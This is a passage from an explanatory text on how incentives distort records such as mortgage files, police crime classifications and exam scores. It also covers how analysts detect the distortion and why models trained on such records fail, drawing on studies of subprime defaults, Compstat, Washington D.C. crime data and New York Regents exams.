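Rajan and colleagues tested this on about 2.9 million home-purchase loans from a commercial database that covered over 90% of securitised subprime loans. They first looked at interest rates, because a lender that uses soft information will offer different rates to people who look identical on paper. In 1997 the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the house's value) explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates, but by 2006 they explained 50%. In the published version of the study, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), Rajan, Seru and Vig add that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default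 as lenders sold more loans. They describe lenders as ignoring unreported information, which may mean that some lenders still had it but no longer cared about it.

For the main test, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans. The model predicted whether a borrower would default within two years, using the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan, any penalty for early repayment, and how fully the borrower had documented income and assets. They then applied the unchanged model to loans from each later year.

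| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Shortfall in percentage points | Share of defaults not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 | 77% |

The predicted rate halved between 2001 and 2004, partly because the average credit score rose from 611 to 639, which made borrowers look safer. The last row probably understates the problem, because the data ended in May 2008, before many of the 2006 loans were two years old.

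The model's errors were largest among borrowers with low credit scores and large loans relative to the value of the house, for whom soft information should have mattered most. For 2006 loans, the error was about a third smaller for borrowers with credit scores 70 points higher. Rajan and colleagues also fitted separate models for borrowers with full and partial paperwork, refitting them each year on all earlier loans. The shortfall for 2006 loans was 9.8 points with full paperwork and 20.1 points with partial paperwork. However, the two groups had nearly equal errors in 2001 and 2002, so this part of the evidence supports the theory only for later loans.

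They also ran a placebo test, repeating the exercise where the theory predicts no effect. Models fitted to low-documentation loans from the late 1990s predicted default rates on similar loans from 1999 and 2000 to within one percentage point of the actual rates, which were 11% to 12%. An ordinary check on held-out data would have been just as reassuring and given no warning of what happened after 2000.

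### Falling house prices and other explanations

Falling house prices are the main rival explanation. A borrower in difficulty can usually sell the house and repay the loan, unless the house is worth less than the debt. The national price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, so there was no such fall in the first two years of any loan made up to 2004. The model still failed to predict more than half of the defaults among the 2004 loans.

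For the later loans, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known. They also refitted the model each year.

| Version of the model | Shortfall for 2005 loans | Shortfall for 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 1997–2000 loans and frozen | 14.7 points | 25.5 points |
| Refitted each year | 8.3 points | 15.1 points |
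| Refitted each year, with future house prices | 4.9 points | 6.1 points |

They conclude that about half of the error remains, but this is half of the refitted model's error and only a third (2005) or a quarter (2006) of the frozen model's. House prices do not account for all of the fall from the first row to the second, because the refitted model had already learned from loans made after lenders changed their behaviour.

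State averages can miss a neighbourhood where prices collapsed, so house prices may still explain some of the remaining error. Comparing low-documentation loans with full-documentation loans helps address this, because both groups faced much the same local markets. About 82% of the zip codes with the most low-documentation loans were also among those with the most full-documentation loans. The errors remained larger for low-documentation loans even after the adjustment for prices. This argument assumes that a downturn hits both groups equally hard, which is doubtful, since people who can't document their income may have less secure incomes.

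Another possibility is that lenders knowingly accepted riskier borrowers because selling loans gave them cheaper money. They should then have charged those borrowers more, widening the spread of interest rates among people with the same score, but the spread shrank by almost 7% a year at low scores and 2.5% at higher ones. Borrowers might also have inflated their own credit scores, as applicants elsewhere have adapted to a known scoring rule. But an inflated score should drop soon after the loan, and in a separate set of loans such drops were more common among people with high scores, for whom the default model had worked best.

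### False facts about equity and occupancy

Some of the records were also false, although everything described so far could have happened with accurate ones. In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) found that 7% to 14% of the loans investors bought had false information about the borrower's housing equity, the part of the house's value not owed to lenders.

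The falsehood concerned second liens, which are additional loans secured on the same house. Someone who buys a $200,000 house with a $160,000 mortgage appears to have put in $40,000. If a second loan supplied that $40,000, the borrower has no equity in the house and will owe more than it is worth if its price falls at all. A file that omits the second loan shows a loan-to-value ratio of 80% when the true figure is 100%.

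Misrepresented loans defaulted at a 70% higher rate than similar loans. Sellers also misreported occupancy, recording investors' properties as the buyers' own homes. Piskorski and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound.

A rough calculation suggests that hidden second liens explain only a little of the default model's failure. If none of the loans from 1997 to 2000 had a hidden second lien, but 14% of the 2004 loans did and defaulted at a 70% higher rate, the average default rate would rise by about 10%. That would lift the prediction for 2004 from 6.1% to 6.7%, but the actual rate was 13.9%. False statements about occupancy, income or the value of the house would add to the effect, but to close the gap they would have to be far more common than hidden liens or raise the default rate far more.

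The two faults also need different remedies. A back-check can expose a hidden second loan because another lender has a record of it, but it cannot recover what a lender would have learned from an interview that never took place. The faults may still have reinforced each other, since a lender that has stopped reading files closely is less likely to notice an inflated appraisal.

Piskorski and colleagues think the misreporting probably happened late in the chain between lender and investor. If so, the lender's file could have described a loan correctly even when the investors' file did not, and a developer who trained a model on each file would get different models. They found misreporting at all the reputable firms that sold these securities.

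Pools that contained misrepresented loans did not sell at a discount. Investors may have been deceived, or they may have been willing to pay the same price anyway. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a reply to an earlier draft, argues that any deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions and so probably played no significant part in the crisis. The dispute hardly matters for a model trained on the disclosures, because the entries were false whether or not investors relied on them.

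### The Lucas critique

Rajan and colleagues present their result as a case of the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. In 1976 economists were using statistical models of the economy to compare policies that no government had yet tried. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote such a model as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ includes the government's policy, $\varepsilon$ is random shocks, and $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists changed $x$ and kept $\theta$ fixed. Lucas objected that $\theta$ summarises people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect, so a new policy will change $\theta$ as well.

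In one of Lucas's examples, people spend more of a pay rise that they expect to last than of a windfall. The measured link between income and spending therefore depends on how lasting past changes in income were, and it will mislead a government that plans a one-off payment. Lucas added that good short-term forecasts don't show that a model can predict what would happen under a different policy, because forecasters kept their models accurate by refitting them and correcting for recent errors.

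The same reasoning applies to a default model. Let $D$ mean default, $r$ the record and $s$ the soft information. Among the loans that a lender makes,

$$P(D \mid r) = \sum_s P(D \mid r, s)\,P(s \mid r)$$

The first term on the right describes how likely each kind of borrower is to default. The second describes which kinds of borrower with that record get a loan, which depends on the lender's screening. In the example of 100 applicants, bad borrowers received 5.9% of the loans while the lender interviewed applicants and 20% once it stopped. A model trained on the loan records can estimate only the left-hand side. It treats the 5.9% as a fixed property of people with that credit score, although the figure depends on interviews that aren't recorded in the file.

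More data would not have helped much. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can make the predictions worse, because it mixes loans from different regimes. Refitting the model every year reduced the errors, but the model still lagged behind as lenders sold more and more loans. The people who used such models seem to have been slow to notice. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%, but only in November 2007. Rating agencies could also have protected the top-rated securities in 2005 and 2006 by requiring other investors to absorb more of the losses first. Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak link between the size of this protection and how badly their default model failed on the loans backing the securities.

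### Comparing errors across incentive regimes

An analyst can use the mortgage study's method to test whether incentives have shaped other sets of records. The analyst fits a model to records from a time or place where the reporting incentive was weak, applies it unchanged where the incentive was strong, and checks whether the errors lean in one direction. If the records mean the same thing in both settings, the predictions should be too high about as often as they are too low. If people have adjusted their records or conduct in response to the incentive, outcomes should be worse than the model predicts, especially where the adjustment was easiest or most profitable.

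Almost any model loses some accuracy on new data, so the analyst should state in advance the expected direction of the error and the group it will affect most. A placebo test within the weak-incentive period then shows how much error to expect even without stronger incentives to misreport. The result is less specific than an estimate of the misreporting rate from the effects of a diagnosis, because careless lending and false entries both make defaults exceed the prediction.

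The test needs an outcome that the people who write the records can't easily falsify. Missed mortgage payments fit reasonably well, because investors notice when payments stop. The test also needs a baseline with weak incentives, and the mortgage baseline was imperfect because lenders were already selling about a third of their subprime loans in the 1990s, and the database contained only loans they had sold. If those lenders had picked their worst loans to sell, the baseline would have been too pessimistic, and lending standards would have fallen by more than the errors show.

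The most serious difficulty is that other conditions can change along with the incentive. Securitisation rose steadily nationwide, so anything else that rose after 2000 could produce a similar pattern of errors. For instance, the number of loans in the sample more than quadrupled between 2001 and 2006, and many of the new borrowers may have been people earlier lenders would never have considered. Other changes can also hide bad lending. When Rajan and colleagues accounted for house prices, the errors for 2002 and 2003 loans grew slightly, which suggests that rising prices had been hiding some of it. An average error near zero is therefore weak evidence that the records are sound.

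A stronger design compares people who face different incentives over the same case at the same time. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) does this with large loans that several banks fund together. Each bank makes its own estimate of the borrower's risk, and a lower estimate can make the bank look better capitalised to its regulator. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates than other banks in the same loan, even after allowing for lasting differences between banks. House prices or a recession cannot easily explain the gap, because the banks were judging the same borrower in the same economy. Like the comparison with traditional Medicare, this one would miss any bias that all the banks shared.

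## Crime statistics and the systems that forecast crime

Police commanders often answer for the number of serious crimes in their area, while their own officers decide which crimes to record as serious. For many crimes, the police file is the only official trace, so there is no outside fact to check it against, whereas missed payments eventually provide a check on a bad mortgage record. Systems that forecast crime learn from these files, and some police departments have used the forecasts to decide where to send patrols.

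### From a call to a published count

The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) describes how Washington, D.C., produces its crime figures. A resident calls 911, and a dispatcher at a separate city agency puts the call into a broad category. An officer goes to the scene, writes up what happened and chooses an offence from the criminal code. A sergeant or lieutenant approves the report or sends it back. Approved reports feed the public counts, which cover nine offence categories and include only the most serious offence in each incident.

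A crime can drop out of the nine categories at any of these steps. In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to log calls about three separate burglaries as one incident, believing they concerned a single event. The police recorded the burglaries correctly only because the dispatcher questioned the instruction. An officer at the scene can also talk the victim out of filing a complaint. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, cite accounts of New York precinct commanders who went to crime scenes to do this.

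Officers have the most discretion when they choose which offence to record. The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025) quotes testimony from a Washington commander who recalled narratives in which a resident came home to an open door and a missing television. Officers had recorded an unlawful entry and a theft. Both labels were technically true, but the proper charge was burglary, and unlawful entry is not one of the nine public categories. The label alone does not show whether the officer was careless, mistaken or trying to keep the burglary count down.

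Authorised users of the department's records software could change the offence recorded in an approved report without a second approval and without notifying the officer who wrote the report. The software kept a history of these edits, which could have exposed manipulation, but no unit routinely reviewed it.

Many downgrades are legitimate. A witness may retract a story, or a camera may show that a robbery did not happen as the victim described. A reviewer can often identify the unjustified ones by comparing the recorded offence with the report's narrative, which usually still includes details such as a missing television. Washington had an independent unit that did this, but the police department disbanded it around 2013. A model trained to imitate the department's past choices would learn to label some burglaries as unlawful entries.

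### Compstat

Commanders care about these labels largely because of Compstat, a management system that the New York police introduced in 1994 under Commissioner Bill Bratton. Staff map recent crimes, and senior officers question each area commander about the figures at regular, often combative meetings. Most large American departments later adopted something similar, including Washington's, which began to do so in 2002.

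Eckhouse (2020), in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, uses a simple model to explain why such monitoring can backfire. An officer can shirk, do guaranteed work that always yields a visible result (such as an arrest for a minor offence), or start a long-term project, such as a difficult investigation, that succeeds with probability $p$. A supervisor checks with probability $m$ and imposes a penalty $z$ on an officer who has nothing to show. If $y_s$, $y_g$ and $y_l$ are what the three options are worth to the officer without any checks, their values with checks are

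$$\text{shirking: } y_s - mz \qquad \text{guaranteed: } y_g \qquad \text{long-term: } y_l - (1-p)mz$$

An unfinished investigation looks the same as a nap, so both incur the penalty. Suppose the three options are worth 10, 5 and 8, half of all investigations succeed, and the penalty is 20.

| Chance of a check | Shirking | Guaranteed work | Long-term project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 8 |
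| 25% | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The officer shirks if there are no checks and investigates if there is a moderate chance of being checked. If the chance is higher, the officer switches to guaranteed work, despite preferring to investigate. Eckhouse counts data manipulation as guaranteed work because relabelling a crime reliably improves the figures before the next meeting, while the manipulation is usually exposed much later, if at all.

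### Washington, 2025 to 2026

Washington's police chiefs had held crime briefings once a week since the 1990s. Pamela Smith, chief for about two years until she resigned in December 2025, held five a week, two in person and three by video. One commander called them "an atonement for our sins". Another left a briefing feeling like the robber after their district had about 13 robberies in one night.

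The dispute over Washington's crime figures became national in August 2025, when President Trump declared a crime emergency in the city and took temporary control of its police. He alleged that officials had manipulated statistics to make the city look safer, while local officials said crime was already falling. Nearly everyone who investigated or answered the allegation therefore had a stake in the result.

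Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee interviewed seven serving district commanders and a suspended one. They concluded that Smith had pressed commanders to lower the public numbers by any means. Several commanders said she humiliated people who brought bad news and transferred or demoted some of them. The clearest example of an instruction involved a shooting in which nobody was hit. The commander considered it assault with a dangerous weapon, which is in the public count, but an executive assistant chief ruled that it was endangerment with a firearm, which the count leaves out. The committee's press release, *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report* (2025), accuses Smith of having "at times directed" manipulation, but in this example the order came from one of her subordinates.

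Five days later the House Oversight Committee's Democrats published a rebuttal based on the same interviews, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025). It quotes one commander who had felt no pressure to lower classifications, and others who wanted accurate data because they used it to deploy officers. Commander B pointed out that hiding crimes would lose a district some of its officers. This gave commanders a reason to report accurately, but it did not prevent the mislabelled burglaries described above, which Commander B had noticed on taking over a district. The Republicans had not published the full transcripts when the Democrats replied, so outsiders could not judge which side had quoted more fairly.

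The two sides also disagree about whether cases recorded under the newer offences would previously have been recorded as more or less serious crimes. The city council had recently created several intermediate offences, including endangerment with a firearm. Commander A thought that the department was using that offence to avoid recording assaults. Commander D believed that most of these cases would previously have been recorded as unlawful discharge of a firearm, a lesser offence, so the new label made them look more serious. The counts could help settle this, because if Commander D is right, unlawful discharges should have fallen as endangerment cases rose, with little change in assaults.

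Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for Washington, ran a separate criminal investigation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*, her office reviewed almost 6,000 reports, interviewed more than 50 witnesses and found that a "significant number" of misclassified reports had made crime look lower than it was. Pirro said the conduct was not criminal and left the matter to the police. Her statement did not include a misreporting rate. The House Oversight Committee Democrats cite a leaked draft that found only ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified as assaults with a dangerous weapon, and six misclassified endangerment cases, none of which belonged in that category. These small numbers weaken the Republicans' firearm example, but they do not cover burglary or theft.

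The police department's internal investigation went furthest in blaming individuals. The department has not released the 554-page report. The Washington Times (2026) reports that it linked 19 officers to misconduct over crime data, and that some had altered reports for dozens of crimes and others had done so hundreds of times. The department proposed to fire 13 of them. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*, based partly on a copy of the document, says investigators accused some officials of pressing officers to record violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences. The investigators criticised Smith's treatment of her commanders but did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. Smith denies manipulating statistics. The disciplinary cases were still open in late July 2026. Eleven officers were then on leave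 and two had left the department, according to Newsday (2026).

WTOP's *Bowser slams ‘politically motivated’ House committee report on DC crime data* reports that Mayor Muriel Bowser objected to the House committee's motives, method and timing. She also asked the city's inspector general to investigate.

### The inspector general's review

News outlets drew opposite conclusions from the inspector general's findings, published on July 28, 2026. WTOP reported in *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026) that there was no evidence of intentional manipulation. Crozier (2026) claimed the reverse in the headline *DC agency confirms police rigged crime stats the Left pinned against Trump*. The findings support neither conclusion, because the inspectors examined the department's controls and left the allegations to the other inquiries. They state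 that their work was "not intended to determine the factual accuracy of specific incidents".

The D.C. Office of the Inspector General sampled 107 reports from 2021 to 2025 that supervisors had sent back to officers. Supervisors had rejected 66 of them (62%) because the narrative was blank or thin, or because other required information was missing. In 13 cases the supervisor gave no reason. The sample is useful evidence of sloppy paperwork, but it doesn't measure the rate of downgrading because it excludes approved reports. A supervisor who wants fewer recorded burglaries will approve a report that labels a burglary as unlawful entry.

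More relevant evidence appears near the end, in an observation on the department's culture. Some of the staff interviewed described supervisors who had influenced classifications to fit "anticipated or desired crime trends", which is the conduct the other inquiries alleged. The inspectors held 30 voluntary interviews but do not say how many people described this conduct or whether anyone checked their accounts. They also learned that staff had no reliable way to report wrongdoing anonymously, so the interviews may understate the problem.

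The department accepted all five of the inspectors' recommendations and is creating an office to check classifications. The office will be independent of patrol commanders, but it will be part of the executive office of the chief, who is also accountable for the city's totals. The department declined to compare crime reports with 911 calls, saying that dispatchers do not know the criminal code and that an officer at the scene will often reach a different conclusion. Each mismatch should therefore not be treated as an error, but the calls could still help identify districts that deserve a closer look, such as one where an unusual share of burglary calls never became burglary reports.

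Crime in Washington still appears to have fallen. All eight commanders said that it had dropped since 2023. Homicides, which are hard to hide, fell every year after that, and Pirro did not dispute the decline. But downgrading can distort the size of the decline. If the police downgrade a constant share of serious assaults, the recorded percentage change stays correct. But if true assaults fall from 1,000 to 900 while the downgraded share rises from 5% to 15%, recorded assaults fall from 950 to 765, so a 10% decline appears in the records as almost 20%.

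Pirro instead argued that Trump had reduced crime by more than the figures showed, because the earlier numbers had been too low (Fox 5 DC, *Pirro says Trump reduced DC crime 'more than originally thought'*). Her argument holds only if the police recorded crimes more honestly after the federal intervention than before it.

### Rapes marked as unfounded

The Washington inquiries relied on testimony and on rereading files, which is too slow for a national study. Eckhouse instead looked for a kind of manipulation that shows up in published data. The FBI collects the number of reported crimes that each department marks as "unfounded", meaning that the police concluded no crime took place. The crime count excludes unfounded reports.

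Police could label any crime unfounded, but Eckhouse argues that rape is the easiest to dismiss this way. Many people wrongly believe that women often invent rape complaints, so an officer who dismisses one has a ready excuse. Officers have no such excuse for dismissing car thefts, even though some owners do invent thefts to claim insurance. If a city adopts Compstat and the share of rape complaints labeled unfounded jumps while the share for car thefts stays level, manipulation is a more likely explanation than better record-keeping.

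To test this, Eckhouse collected the dates on which large American cities adopted Compstat and matched them with FBI data for 1990 to 2013. The main sample has 47 police departments, eight of which had no data on unfounded reports and drop out of this test. The regression is

$$U_{it} = \beta C_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + a_i + b_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $U$ is the share of reports that city $i$ marked as unfounded in year $t$, and $C$ is 1 once the city has Compstat and 0 before. The term $a_i$ absorbs lasting differences between cities, $b_t$ absorbs changes common to all cities in a given year, and $X$ contains population and racial composition. The effect of Compstat is $\beta$.

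| Crime | Change in unfounded share | Same, with population controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rape | +2.0 points (0.5) | +1.6 points (0.5) |
| Car theft | +0.5 points (0.3) | +0.3 points (0.3) |
| Murder | −0.6 points (0.5) | −0.7 points (0.5) |

The brackets give standard errors. On average, departments marked 6.8% of rapes as unfounded, so Eckhouse's preferred estimate of 1.9 percentage points is a 28% rise. The results for car theft and murder are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Checking these two crimes follows the same logic as testing for false diagnosis codes among diagnoses that do not affect payment.

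The design assumes that the true share of mistaken or invented reports did not jump when Compstat arrived, though it does not require every unfounded report to be false. A change that affected only rape cases, such as a new head of the sex crimes unit, could break that assumption and still pass both placebo tests, but it would have to coincide with Compstat in many cities. The regression also compares later adopters with early ones, which can bias the estimate if the effect of Compstat grows over time. The standard error of the car theft result leaves room for an increase of about one point, so better record-keeping may explain part of the rise for rape.

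The motive for the manipulation is also less certain than the manipulation itself. Marking a rape as unfounded lowers the crime count and counts as solving the case. Eckhouse finds that unfounded reports account for more than half of the improvement in the share of rapes solved, so officers may have been trying to improve either figure. Eckhouse treats the measure as a lower bound on manipulation because it misses crimes that police relabel as lesser offences, the practice alleged in the Washington inquiries.

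Compstat also changed what police did. Outside New York, it was associated with at least 3,500 more arrests for minor offences per city each year. These arrests happened, so this is genuine modification, but a model that used them to measure disorder would count a change in police management as a rise in disorder. Recorded serious crime did not fall, although the estimate is imprecise. This is a poor result for Compstat, since manipulation alone should have lowered the recorded figures.

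### Forecasting systems and tainted records

Predictive policing systems forecast where crimes will occur or who will be involved in them. Richardson and colleagues asked in 2019 whether such systems had learned from police records made during periods of misconduct. They identified 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed forecasting tools around the time that courts or government investigators found corrupt, racially biased or otherwise unlawful policing. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the forecasting system. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive.

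Tainted police data can be available to a forecasting system without the system using it. Richardson and colleagues found strong evidence that such data was used in Chicago, thought its use extremely likely in New Orleans, and described only a high risk of it in Maricopa County, Arizona. Use was hard to establish largely because vendors and police disclosed little about their data. The researchers did not compare any system's forecasts with those of one trained on clean records, so the claim that tainted data had sent officers to the wrong places was a reasonable inference rather than a measurement.

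The study also defines "dirty data" broadly, including racially biased stops and planted evidence as well as manipulated statistics. These faults can push a forecast in opposite directions. False arrests make a neighbourhood look more criminal and attract more police, while downgrading offences makes it look safer. Richardson and colleagues mention the effect of downgrading in a footnote, but regard excessive policing of minority neighbourhoods as the far more serious civil rights problem.

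Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, which hid a 7% rise in violent crime. By the time the *Los Angeles Times* exposed this in 2015, the department was already working with PredPol, a forecasting company, but there is no evidence on whether the wrong records reached its system. PredPol said that it avoided officers' bias by leaving out drug offences and traffic citations and using only the type, place and time of crimes that victims reported. That precaution would not catch a downgraded assault, because even when the victim's report is sincere, an officer decides which type of crime to record.

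Several well-known systems have since closed. Chicago retired its list of people at risk of involvement in shootings in 2019, and Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. PredPol's maker, renamed Geolitica, shut down at the end of 2023. ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection company, acquired HunchLab, another place-based system. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, which downgrading affects most directly.

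### How downgrading moves patrols

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, that each have 100 serious assaults a month. Victims report all of them, but South's officers downgrade 30% to lesser offenses, so the records show 100 in North and 70 in South. The city has 34 patrols and starts with 17 in each district. Each month it forecasts that the previous month's recorded assaults will repeat, and divides the patrols in proportion to that forecast. In the second month, South gets 14 patrols and North gets 20.

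As with the clinic's false codes, an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the mistake.

Suppose first that patrols deter crime, so that a district has two more assaults a month for each patrol it loses and two fewer for each it gains. South's true assaults rise to 106 and its recorded assaults to about 74, so the city returns one patrol. This corrects part of the error, but South never gets back to 17 patrols.

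Suppose instead that the offence has no victim to call the police, as with drug dealing, so the records contain only what patrols find. The number of offences found is proportional to the number of patrols, and South again downgrades 30% of them. South is then assigned fewer patrols, which find fewer offences, and the lower count is used to justify reducing patrols further.

| Month | South's patrols if victims report and patrols deter | South's patrols if police record only what patrols find |
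|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 14.7 | 8.7 |

South's patrols settle at just under 15 in the first case and shrink towards zero in the second. Real systems would change more slowly because they use years of data, and a department can overrule them. But the example shows that false records lead to runaway feedback only if patrols also affect what gets recorded.

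### Crimes that victims do not report

A forecast can go wrong in the same way without police misconduct. *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, by Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), concerns victims reporting crimes less often in some places than in others. In a hypothetical third district, East, officers record everything accurately, but 30 of 100 victims never call.

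| District | True assaults | Victims who call | Assaults recorded as serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| East | 100 | 70 | 70 |

A forecasting system given only the last column will treat the two districts identically. But the districts need different remedies, since stricter review of officers' labels would help only South. Comparing calls with records reveals the gap only in South. A victim survey, which asks a random sample of residents about crimes they have suffered, would show that both records are too low, but analysts would also need the calls to tell why. The two problems can also reinforce each other, because victims who expect the police to play down a complaint have less reason to make one.

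Unreported crime is common. CREST, a British security research centre, puts the share of crimes unknown to the police as high as 67% for damage and 61% for threats, and notes that it varies between neighbourhoods. It recommends matching police records with victim surveys to estimate what is missing. It also reports simulations in which taking the logarithm of crime rates often reduced or removed the bias in statistical models. The reason is easiest to see when the police record a fixed share $k$ of the true number of crimes $C$:

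$$\log(kC) = \log k + \log C$$

If recorded crime is a constant share $k$ of actual crime $C$, the missing crimes lower the logarithm of every figure by the same amount, which a regression can absorb in its constant term. This works for unreported crime if the share that victims report is unrelated to what the analyst is studying. Downgrading under Compstat probably violates that condition, because commanders face the most pressure when crime in their district rises, so $k$ would fall as $C$ rises.

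## Grades, exam scores and the algorithms that use them

Teachers and schools look good when marks rise, just as police commanders look good when recorded crime falls. In the late 2000s New York City rated its high schools from A to F largely on how many pupils passed state exams. University teachers also need students to choose their courses. Claybaugh (2025), in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*, explains that full courses at Harvard guarantee teaching work for graduate students and can bring a department new posts. Junior teachers there also worry that bad ratings from students will harm their careers. An analysis in Claybaugh's appendix found that grades predict those ratings only weakly, but teachers believe that grades matter, and that belief can be enough to give them an incentive to report higher ones.

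The share of A grades at Harvard rose from 24% in 2005 to 60.2% in 2025. This does not prove inflation, because students may have improved. They say they work harder, reporting 6.3 hours a week outside class on each course in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015. Better evidence of inflation comes from a survey by Claybaugh's office, in which about half of the teachers said they could not award the grades students had earned. The office chose people with particular teaching and advising roles rather than a random sample.

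Whether 60% is too many also depends on what an A is supposed to mean. Harvard's handbook reserves it for "extraordinary distinction", and work that most students produce is not extraordinary, however good it is. If an A meant only that a student had mastered the material, 60% could be accurate. An analyst needs evidence besides the grades to tell whether students are better or teachers are more lenient.

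### Bunching in New York's exams

In New York the pass mark provided that extra evidence. The state's high school exams, the Regents Examinations, are scored from 0 to 100. Pupils needed 65 in five core subjects for a standard diploma, and for some years 55 was enough for a lesser one. Teachers marked the papers of pupils at their own school. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.6 million core exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010.

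Andrews (2016) reports that pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history, though the two scores should normally be about equally common. An excess of recorded values just on the rewarded side of a threshold is called bunching. Pupils could not have caused this bunching by aiming for 65, because only the markers had the charts that convert points into final scores.

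To measure the bunching, Dee and colleagues estimated how many papers would have received each score if nobody had inflated any. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of papers at each score, leaving out the scores near the pass mark that markers might have changed, because the gap and spike there would have distorted the curve. They then compared the curve with the recorded scores. The figures below are for an invented maths exam.

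| Score | Papers expected from the curve | Papers recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 190 | 120 | −70 |
| 61 | 194 | 115 | −79 |
| 62 | 198 | 111 | −87 |
| 63 | 202 | 108 | −94 |
| 64 | 206 | 106 | −100 |
| 65 | 210 | 620 | +410 |

There are 430 papers missing below the pass mark and 410 extra papers on it. If markers moved papers from one side to the other, these are two imperfect counts of the same papers, so Dee and colleagues average them:

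$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_{s=60}^{64}(\hat F_s - F_s) + (F_{65} - \hat F_{65})\right]$$

where $F_s$ is the recorded number of papers with score $s$ and $\hat F_s$ is the number on the curve. The average here is 420, which is 42% of the 990 papers that should have fallen just short. In the real exams, Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers inflated 43.9% of marginal scores, or about 6% of all papers.

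The bunching at the pass mark is hard to explain as teachers honestly correcting mistakes. State rules did require a second marking of maths and science papers that scored 60 to 64, but honest corrections would lower some scores and raise others well above the pass mark of 65. Almost all the extra maths and science papers were at exactly 65. The city's younger pupils also took tests with important thresholds, but the state marked those centrally, and the scores showed no bunching.

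Researchers can use the same method on other records with a threshold, such as pollution readings clustered below a legal limit. It estimates how many records were changed but not which ones. It also misses general leniency, because a teacher who adds five points to every paper moves the whole curve and leaves no gap in it. Looking for bunching would therefore not have revealed a gradual rise in grades like Harvard's.

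### After the marking rules changed

In June 2010 schools inflated between 62% and 73% of marginal scores at the 65 mark. Newspapers exposed the practice in February 2011, and that May the state told schools to stop re-scoring papers. That June schools inflated 13% to 17% of marginal scores. In June 2012 about half the schools sent papers to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them. Inflation fell to almost nothing for those schools but stayed at about 12% for the rest. It disappeared once every school had switched to central marking. Publicity may partly explain the fall in 2011, but the difference between the two groups in 2012 is hard to explain except by who marked the papers.

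Dee and colleagues used these reforms to estimate how a false pass affected pupils. They compared pupils who scored near the pass mark with those who scored somewhat higher, before and after the reforms. A false pass raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. Pupils who failed usually studied the material again. For every 27 who lost a first-time pass because of the reforms, about 16 passed within two years, and some of them scored well above 65.

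Graduation cannot be used to check whether Regents scores are accurate, because the diploma requires a pass and a false pass therefore helps a pupil graduate. A model that predicts graduation from the scores would look accurate even if many of the passes were false. Zapzalka and colleagues avoided this problem when they used deaths to test diagnosis codes, because a false cancer code does not cause death. To find out whether pupils know algebra, a developer would need a different outcome, such as a later exam marked by strangers.

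### Kindness or self-interest

Dee and colleagues found little sign that teachers inflated scores more often when more was at stake, as would be expected if they did it to protect their schools or earn more.

| Stronger incentive | Weaker incentive | Marginal scores inflated, stronger | Marginal scores inflated, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, with city and federal school ratings | 2001–2002, before both | 42.4% | 60.0% |
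| School had missed its federal target | School had met it | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| School had a D or F from the city | School had an A or B | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| School could earn staff bonuses for results | School could not | 41.3% | 44.2% |

The last comparison is the most convincing because it comes from a randomised experiment that offered schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included exam passes. Dee and colleagues conclude that altruism was an important motive. Within a school, well-behaved pupils were more likely to get the extra points, so teachers seem to have considered who the pupil was. The practice also tended to continue where the same teachers stayed.

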